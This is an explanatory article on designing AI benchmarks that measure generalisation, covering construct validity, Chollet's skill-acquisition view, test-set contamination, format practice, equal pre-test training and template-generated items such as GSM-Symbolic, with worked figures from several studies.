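# Designing AI benchmarks that measure generalisation and resist training to the test

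## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines it as one or more datasets paired with a metric, a rule that turns answers into a score. The pair represents a task or set of capabilities, and a research community adopts it to compare methods. An item is a single question or task that is marked separately. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths, each item is a word problem. The system writes a short answer, and the metric checks whether it exactly matches the correct one.

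Benchmarks grew out of the machine learning practice of splitting data into a training set and a test set, which Hardt calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). The system learns from the training set, and its developers hold back the test set to measure how well it handles examples it did not learn from. Hardt recalls that statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet. Tests of this kind date from the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), new benchmarks now appear regularly, and new models regularly beat them.

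### An arithmetic test

Suppose a school wants to know whether its pupils can add, so it sets them fifty sums of two-digit numbers, such as 47 + 38. The teachers care about the ability to add rather than these particular sums, but they cannot measure that ability directly, as they could a pupil's height. Social scientists use the word "construct" for the hidden ability a test aims to measure, as distinct from the score it produces. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the word to the capabilities of language models.

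Test design needs a few more terms, and the same test supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Task family | Tasks that pose the same kind of problem and share a rule, skill or solution method | All sums of two two-digit numbers |
| Instance | One concrete task from a family | 47 + 38 |
| Task sequence | Tasks in a fixed order, where later ones use what the system learned or produced in earlier ones | Add up a bill, then use the total to work out the change |
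| Battery | A set of task families that testers give together and read as a whole | Sums, subtractions, word problems and estimates |
| Item-specific training | Training or tuning on the test's own items or on close copies | Drilling 47 + 38, or 38 + 47 |
| Family-specific training | Training or tuning on many look-alikes without seeing the test items | Drilling thousands of other two-digit sums |
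| Contamination | The presence of test items or their answers in the training data, whether anyone intended it or not | The answer sheet sits on a web page that the system learned from |
| Held-out family | A whole family of which developers have seen no instance before the test | Sums in base eight, which nobody mentioned until the day |
| Generalisation gap | The fall in score from familiar tasks to unfamiliar tasks of matched difficulty | 95% on the usual sums, 70% on equally hard ones of a new kind: 25 points |
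| Joint pass rate | The share of families in which a system passes every linked task | All linked tasks right in six families out of ten: 60% |
| Harness | The software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions | The program that shows each sum and provides scratch paper |
| Saturation | The state of a test on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them | Every leading system gets 50 out of 50 |

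### Two inferences from one score

Suppose a system gets 45 of the fifty two-digit sums right. Drawing a conclusion about the system from that 90% involves two inferences. The first is that the system would get roughly 90% of all two-digit sums right. The second is that its performance on two-digit sums reflects its ability at addition in general or, if the test has a broader title, at "mathematical reasoning". The chapter *Validity*, from a Stanford textbook on AI evaluation, separates the two and points out that larger item pools and tighter confidence intervals make only the first more precise.

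A line of algebra shows why. Write *s* for the observed score, *k* for the system's success rate on all items of the kind tested, and *a* for its success rate across everything the title covers. Then

*s* − *a* = (*s* − *k*) + (*k* − *a*).

The number of items affects only the first bracket, not the second. If the items are drawn at random, the error in the first bracket tends to shrink as the test grows. For example, there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so an addition test could include every pair, and the first bracket would be exactly zero. A program that merely stores the 8,100 answers would score 100% on this test and still be unable to add 123 and 4.

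Even predicting performance on more items of the same kind requires a fair sample of those items, which benchmarks often lack. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

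Adding items to a benchmark can make its score misleading if the new items change the mix of easy and hard ones. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. The tester then adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If the agent solves all of those, its score rises from 50% to about 95%, even though it navigates no better than before.

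Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the ability behind it. *Validity* uses the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition, under which a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark whose designers scraped the items from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings are very stable, but the top models are the ones that had that site in their training data. The same models win when the test is run again because they have memorised solutions.

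Scores alone don't show what caused them, so researchers collect indirect evidence. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and both should agree less with a test of something else, such as commonsense knowledge (discriminant validity). But the two mathematics tests will also agree if some models have memorised more of both tests than others have.

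A benchmark's validity depends on the claim its scores are used to support as well as on the test itself. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when its scores are used as evidence of "logical reasoning". Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Competition for high scores tends to reduce a test's validity further, as Goodhart's law describes: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

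### How far a system can generalise

How far a system has to generalise depends on how much the test differs from what it has practised. A system that has already seen 47 + 38 can answer it from memory. A new instance, such as 52 + 19 for a system that has practised other two-digit sums, requires some generalisation. A new family of problems, such as sums in base eight, requires more, because the practised procedure fails and the system has to work out what has changed. A new domain requires the most, as when a system that has practised only arithmetic has to plan a delivery route or learn an unfamiliar board game.

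*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a similar scale. Local generalisation, or robustness, is success on new points from a known distribution. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. The two scales match only loosely, since handling a new family of sums is a much smaller step than making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

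A benchmark task can be new to the system alone or to its developer as well. Chollet uses "system-centric generalisation" for a system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered, and "developer-aware generalisation" for its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. An engineer might study a type of puzzle, work out how to solve it and write the method into a program. Every test puzzle would be new to the program, but the engineer would have done the reasoning. Training data can provide the same kind of help. A company that notices two-digit sums on a benchmark and generates a million of them for training has prepared its system for that whole type of task, even if it first removed all fifty test items from the training data.

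### Buying skill

Chollet's central argument starts from the claim that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by supplying training data, which he calls experience. Doing either doesn't necessarily make the system better at other tasks.

Chess is his example of the first. In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess called on the full range of human reasoning, so a machine would need abilities such as planning and learning to master it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its makers had learned how to build a machine for chess and similar board games.

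To illustrate the second, he imagines a table that stores situations with good responses and meets each new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. Adding entries never improves the table's ability to generalise, which depends entirely on how similarity is defined. Yet with enough entries, the table could master any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

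If skill has a price, a fair comparison has to take the price into account. Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation involved. Stripped of notation, the formula averages this quantity over the tasks in the range:

value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

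A system's priors measure how much of a task's solution it had before training. They are calculated by comparing the length of the shortest program that solves the task with the length of the shortest one that solves it when it can draw on the system as it was before training. If the lengths are 1,000 and 300 bits, the system started with 70% of the solution, and its priors are 0.7. Experience is the sum of the further savings that each step of training makes available. If two learners with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, the one that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.7, and the one that needs 0.9 scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. A program with the answers built in scores almost nothing, because the task required hardly any generalisation from it.

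No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so the formula is more a guide to designing tests than something to calculate. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His ARC-AGI puzzles apply the idea, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency simply as the number of actions a system needs in an environment it has never seen.

Some papers question Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built on the definition could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This is again a concern about construct validity, and a better definition does not remove it. However, Chollet never claimed that his definition was the only correct one, and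 his point that developers can raise a system's skill with more training data or built-in knowledge does not depend on it.

### A program that passed IQ tests

The simplest program on record to score well on a test without the ability it is meant to measure may be the one that Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. The program, about 960 lines of Perl, searched each question for keywords ("next", "number", "sequence"), identified the question type and applied a fixed rule for that type. It averaged 96.27 over twelve IQ tests, where the human average is about 100.

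Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work. Apart from guesses, the program earned its marks on two kinds of question. One asked for the next number or letter in a series, such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, and the program checked for a handful of common patterns. The other asked for letters that complete several words at once, and the program searched a list of 25,143 words. For question types it could not handle, including pictures, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the average result of a random guess. They also reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them.

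The scores vary more than the average suggests. Eight of the twelve tests are named after their author, the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program scored between 95 and 112.5 on those. On three tests from other sources it scored 59, 60 and 84. A different choice of tests would have produced a very different "IQ", which is the same problem as with the mix of items.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo stress that the program still passed tests it had not seen beforehand. It therefore generalised by the system-centric standard, but very little by the developer-aware standard, because its developers had studied a range of IQ tests, listed the usual question types and written the solutions into the program. They meant it to show that conventional IQ tests do not suit machines.

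The same score is evidence of a person's general ability because of how people acquire skills. Chollet makes this argument about chess, but it applies to test scores too. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and their skill is evidence of that ability. A program can acquire the same skill in other ways, so the inference may not hold for it.

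Adding more question types does not by itself make a benchmark score evidence of general ability. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (2017), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues surveyed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests and found very few that tackled more than one kind of test. They also warn of the "big switch", a small program that recognises each kind of problem and passes it to a specialised solver. If developers know a benchmark's ten question families in advance, they may need only to build a separate solver for each.

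### When the skill is all that matters

A sensible objection is that it does not matter how a system acquired a skill if it performs the task well. A shopkeeper who buys software to add up invoices does not care whether it learned to add or an engineer built the arithmetic in. Iranmanesh (2026) describes benchmarking as a pragmatic choice from the beginning, because it let researchers measure what systems do without first settling what intelligence is. Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure if and only if handling that task as specified is the whole goal.

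In that common case, the buyer only needs the score on the sampled items to predict performance on more items of the same kind. The shopkeeper should test the software on a random sample of the shop's own invoices. Training the software specifically on invoices isn't cheating here, because the shopkeeper is paying for that training.

The objection is weak when buyers cannot list their tasks in advance, or when those tasks are likely to change after the purchase. Most users of a general-purpose assistant cannot list theirs. The objection also does not justify a developer publishing the invoice score under the title "reasoning", because evidence about invoices alone cannot support such a broad claim.

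## How training raises a score without raising the ability

Training material that raises a benchmark score varies in how closely it resembles the test. The closest material is the test items themselves with their answers, followed by paraphrases of those items, other questions in the same format, and new tasks of the same kind that a program or another model generates in bulk. None of this requires bad faith, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, some of which contains test items.

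| What the model trains on | What it learns | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own items | Their answers | Fresh items of the same kind |
| Paraphrases and other close equivalents | How to solve those items, and sometimes the rest of the benchmark | A different benchmark for the same ability |
| Other questions in the same format | How to answer in that format | The same questions in another format |
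| Huge numbers of generated look-alikes | Methods that work for that family | A held-out family |

### Memorising leaked items

Suppose a model can solve 70% of problems of the kind a test contains, and has also memorised the answers to 30% of the test's items. It gets all the memorised items right, which gives it 30% of the marks. It solves 70% of the remaining items, which make up 70% of the test, and this adds another 49%. Its total score is 79%, but on new items of the same kind and difficulty it would score 70%.

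More generally, let *k* be the true success rate, *m* the memorised share of the test and *s* the score. Then

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*k*, and the inflation is *s* − *k* = *m*(1 − *k*).

Leakage inflates the scores of weak models most. If 30% of the items leak and a model memorises them, its score rises by 15 points if it can solve half of the problems, but by only 3 if it can solve 90%. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. A model that solves 70% of the problems would score 79% with the leaked items, beating one that solves 75% and has memorised nothing.

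The calculation assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest and that the model always recalls them. Either assumption can be false, so it is hard to work out from a finished model how many points leakage has added. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this problem by leaking answers on purpose. The experiment used 2,048 new coding tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task offered four plausible values to insert into a program, and nothing in the task revealed which was right, so a model that had not been trained on the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had been trained on the answer and the other had not.

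Training on the answers raised accuracy from about 25%, the level of chance, by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. In the formula above, those gains correspond to a memorised share of only 4% to 14%, although each version had trained on each of its answers 64 times. The exact figures depend on the set-up, including how strongly Singh applied the extra training. Still, a model can train on an item without being able to use it later, so the number of leaked items doesn't show how many points the model gained from them.

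Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the effect, and changing the layout of the database or the programming interface still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Rewording is therefore a poor check for memorised answers. A better check uses entirely new items or changes the answers too, for example by putting new numbers into a template.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits a benchmark that the company assembled in 2024. Each of the 500 tasks comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. It passes if all the project's tests, which are hidden from it, succeed. The human repairs and the release notes are public, so the training data of a model trained on public code may well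 include the answers.

To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 received the task description, the human-written fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to elicit details of the task and could change its approach in response to earlier replies. A judge model graded how much specific information the other models revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them itself, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints.

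All three models reproduced material from some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a fragment of a description about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and gave the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password. The hint had not mentioned passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function in another task, recalled the four lines of code that the repair had changed, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.
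- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task number to reproduce details of the description and the repair, including a new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. However, in its audit OpenAI published selected transcripts and did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite or estimate how many points the leakage added.

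The audit also found many faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the description did not. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults. The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks, but the roughly 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

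Leakage helps a model more when the tests are faulty. One task requires an "edit_only" parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for, so a model that repairs the problem as described will probably fail. GPT-5.2 passed after recalling in its reasoning that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the 82 faulty tasks could not be solved without such knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so some of the last few points may well have come from memory.

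OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Similar probing found some leakage there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

### Training on paraphrases

Developers usually clean their training data by searching for text that matches test items, but this misses reworded items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often such items remain in the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items from which a model can learn enough to solve a test item, however different the wording. One example is a worked solution for flattening a nested list, which matched a test item that asked for the same function in other words.

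The search covered 1% of the text from the first stage of training and all of the data from later stages. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems used from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best of the standard filters removed 6.5% of the duplicates found. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and the Olmo team has since dealt with those copies.

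The figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds, because flattening a list is a standard exercise that a person learning Python would also have practised. It matters more how much a model gains from such duplicates. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark as a control.

| Training material | Accuracy before | After, on items with duplicates | After, on the other items | Related benchmark |
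|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66% | 88% | 87% | 28% → 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66% | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28% → 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 37% | 48% | 43% | 50% → 50% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 37% | 28–39% | 28–37% | 50% → 49–51% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55% → 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46% | 55% | 54% | 55% → 67% |

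On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points even on the half without duplicates. Testers who had kept that half private would have seen a large gain on unseen items and might have taken it for better reasoning. The score on the related benchmark did not change, which suggests that Olmo 3 had learned something specific to MuSR. This evidence is weak, though, because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark before and after.

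The other benchmarks gave different results. Training on semantic duplicates did not raise scores on ZebraLogic and sometimes lowered them. On MBPP, it also raised the score on the related benchmark by 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning of Python, so training on paraphrases does not always raise the score without raising the ability.

The first experiments trained models only on duplicates, a far higher share than real training data would contain. In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR items into 10,000 training examples, matching the rate per duplicated item that they had estimated for MBPP in the Olmo data. Three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than they did after training on clean data. For Olmo, part of that difference came from a drop in its score after training on clean data. The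 researchers recommend reporting every target benchmark alongside a control benchmark from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance.

### Practising the task format

A model can also score higher after practising a benchmark's question format. MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, lists four answers under each question, and the model has to pick one by its letter. A model that has the relevant knowledge may still do badly because its training included few questions in that form. Some developers now mix multiple-choice exercises into early training. Others choose their training text with benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that trains a small classifier to recognise the documents most similar to benchmark examples, then keeps the top 10% of the text.

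Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard such practices as cheating, but they show that these practices distort comparisons. They took 56 base models, which are models without later training as assistants, and divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for it:

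accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, so the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, but after the extra training all three families scored about the same for a given amount of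 computing power.

Leaked MMLU items might have explained the newer models' lead on that test, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of other tests. The ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, don't normally label the answer options with letters. Instead, testers record whichever option the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead on these tests in their usual format, but when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Removing the letters from MMLU cut the lead there from 7 points to 1. Memorised facts should have helped in either format, so practice at multiple choice is the better explanation.

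### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that testers should train every model for a benchmark, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent such training. They use the example of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed with each other before and after tuning. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring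 ties, two benchmarks typically put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before tuning and 88% after. For the two maths benchmarks, *τ* rose from 0.55, only slightly above average, to 0.84.

However, a model's score depends on which problems are used to prepare it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared one small model with four different sets of maths problems and found that its accuracy varied by more than 16% depending on the set. Their alternative needs no separate training set. The model is first trained on a single problem with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for giving whichever answer it produces most often for each question.

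They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, and several versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. These versions reportedly led the original by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, most of that lead disappeared. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model and stayed ahead. Equal preparation therefore does not remove every difference, and a lead that remains afterwards is better evidence of a real gain.

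A lead that disappears after extra training is harder to interpret, because the training can teach the ability as well as the format. Some of the 600,000 maths problems may have taught the older models mathematics that the newer ones had already learned, in which case the newer models really were better at mathematics beforehand. This objection largely doesn't apply to MMLU, where the lead shrank when the format changed, without any extra training. The claim about GSM8K depends more on the extra training.

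Equal preparation also means that the test measures what a model can do after practice, whereas most users get the model as released. Zhang and colleagues call ability after practice "potential" and want testers to report it alongside the released model's performance. Their study included no model above 14 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot easily tune some companies' models. Preparation also does not erase answers that only some models have memorised. Most importantly, it makes every model familiar with a type of question, so the scores cannot show how well any of them would handle a type it had never practised.

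### Generating look-alikes in bulk

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were designed so that memorisation would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to be distinct from the others, and official scores come from a private set of puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train for such a test without seeing a single private puzzle:

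1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions with a program.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that it produced, and start again.

The loop can yield millions of puzzles. When it does, many private puzzles will resemble ones the model has already solved, and the model can reuse a practised method where a person would have to work out the rule. This approach, family-specific training, works best when the private puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones and a program can reliably check solutions.

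The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, believes that this happened to both sets, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its one piece of evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. Models receive the grids as digits, each of which stands for a colour. The model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor explained which digit stood for which colour.

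Gemini 3 could hardly have produced the code without ARC material in its training data. But anyone who publishes the public puzzles in colour reveals the code, so the model could have picked it up from ordinary web pages or programs. The evidence does not establish that Google generated puzzles for training or how much of the score came from familiarity, and it gives no sign that private puzzles leaked. The Foundation itself credits recent reasoning models with some real ability to adapt to new tasks.

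The evidence that competitors use generated puzzles is firmer. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with a score of 24%, using a small model, synthetic puzzles and further training during the test. The Foundation concludes that to test generalisation, designers must keep private tasks secret and also make them different in kind from the public ones.

### A fresh test for ImageNet

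A fall in score on fresh items does not always mean that developers trained for the old ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They drew new pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

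Recht and colleagues divide the fall into three parts: the effect of tuning models to the old test images, any difference between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance could account for only about a point. If tuning were to blame, later models should have lost the most, since researchers had been tuning against the same images for longer. In fact AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study fell by less, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the ImageNet models, the new accuracy was close to

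1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The researchers put the fall down to slightly harder pictures. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

The size of the fall is better evidence against memorisation than an unchanged ranking, which would also occur if all the models had memorised the same share of the test. By the formula for leaked items, the best model would have had to memorise 38% of the test images to lose 10.7 points. That is unlikely, because researchers had tuned their settings against those images rather than trained on them.

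A public test can therefore remain useful for ranking systems after years of reuse. A lower score on new items also does not by itself prove leakage, since a small difference in difficulty can lower scores by more than ten points. These findings apply only partly to language models, because ImageNet came with its own training pictures, while developers of language models choose their own training data and seldom publish it.

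### What developers report about overlap

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine models came with enough information to judge how much of the test data had appeared in training. Four had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap figures and the methods used to calculate them. According to the paper, OpenAI had said that GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems were not contaminated, but outsiders then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a more recent set.

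Outsiders without access to a model's training data can still look for signs that it contained test items. They can give the model the start of an item and see whether it completes the rest, check whether it assigns suspiciously high probabilities to unusual words, or test whether it assigns a higher probability to the items in their published order than in other orders. But according to Zhang and colleagues, some of these methods work only if the items appeared often enough in training, and a developer can tune a model not to reveal what it has memorised.

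Disclosure of contamination still appears poor. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types and reports that none of the documents it reviewed covers all five. A private test set addresses one of these types. The detailed ratings call for some caution because two outside coders who applied the scheme often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect.

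Some developers check thoroughly for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of search can catch leaked items and many paraphrases. It could still find nothing wrong with a model trained on a million generated look-alikes, because a look-alike need not duplicate any test item.

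## Generating many tasks from one template

A program can write new items for every test, so answers a model memorised from an old copy no longer help it. John Bormuth described this method, automatic item generation, for educational testing in the 1960s. A specialist writes a template, known as an item model, and a program fills it in. Test designers separate the features that make a question harder ("radicals") from surface details such as names ("incidentals"). Questions that differ only in incidentals should be equally hard, but testers have to confirm this with test-takers' answers.

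### From a question to a generator

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known language-model benchmark of this kind, turned GSM8K questions into templates. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) prints one of the templates in full. Suppose Claire peels 5 onions a minute and fries 25 in 8 minutes, and the question is how long she needs to peel and fry 100. Four steps turn this question into a generator.

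1. **Mark what may vary.** The name, the food and the four numbers become slots.
2. **Set the ranges.** The cook peels 4 to 15 pieces a minute and fries batches of 20 to 50, in steps of five. A batch takes 5 to 20 minutes, and the total is 60 to 200 pieces, in steps of ten.
3. **Write the program that computes the answer.** It divides the total by the peeling rate, then adds the number of batches times the minutes per batch. Claire needs 100 ÷ 5 + (100 ÷ 25) × 8 = 52 minutes.
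4. **Filter out bad instances.** The total must be a multiple of both the peeling rate and the batch size. Otherwise the cook ends up with a part-filled pan, and the question no longer has one clear answer.

The ranges allow 12 × 7 × 16 × 15 = 20,160 combinations of numbers, but only 2,096 meet both conditions, so the filter rejects about 90% of them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked that each template's program gave the right answer for the original question. They read ten random instances per template and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right.

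Harder problems need more careful programs. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) are writing templates for 180 olympiad-level problems. One gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for a certain length as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, with *m* + *n* as the answer. The printed program computes the length correctly, then looks for the nearest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. This works for some triangles, but with sides *BC* = 101, *CA* = 110 and *AB* = 40, which meet the printed conditions, the exact denominator is 3,714,081, so the program returns a wrong answer. The conditions also allow side lengths that cannot form a triangle. Unless a later filter catches such cases, a model that solves the problem correctly would be marked wrong.

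Testers can also ask a language model to write whole items, which makes filtering even more important. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), several models wrote 16,669 items from summaries of existing benchmarks. Automatic checks, a panel of models that attempted the items, and a separate judge model removed 1,776 of them for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. The share removed ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%, depending on which model wrote the items.

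### Fifty thousand instances of one idea

Take a simpler template: "A box holds *a* red pencils and *b* blue pencils. How many pencils are in *c* boxes?" If *a* and *b* run from 1 to 50 and *c* from 1 to 20, the template has

50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 instances.

A system that has memorised 1,000 of the template's 50,000 tasks and can't solve the others would score about 2% on a random sample, while one that has learned to compute (*a* + *b*) × *c* would score 100%. Adding a slot for one of 100 names raises the number of tasks to five million, but a system still only has to learn the same calculation to solve them all.

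The number of instances therefore indicates how hard it would be to memorise the answers, but is almost no guide to how much a system has to understand. A template protects a test well against training on specific items, but does little against training on the family of tasks it generates.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions and tested 25 models on them. Twenty-two of the models scored lower on average on the variants than on the original questions, though the size of the drop varied greatly.

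| Model | 100 original questions | Variants (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88% | 82.1% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% |

The paper suggested contamination as one explanation. It also hypothesised that current language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. As further evidence, it noted that a model's score varied between sets of 100 variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b.

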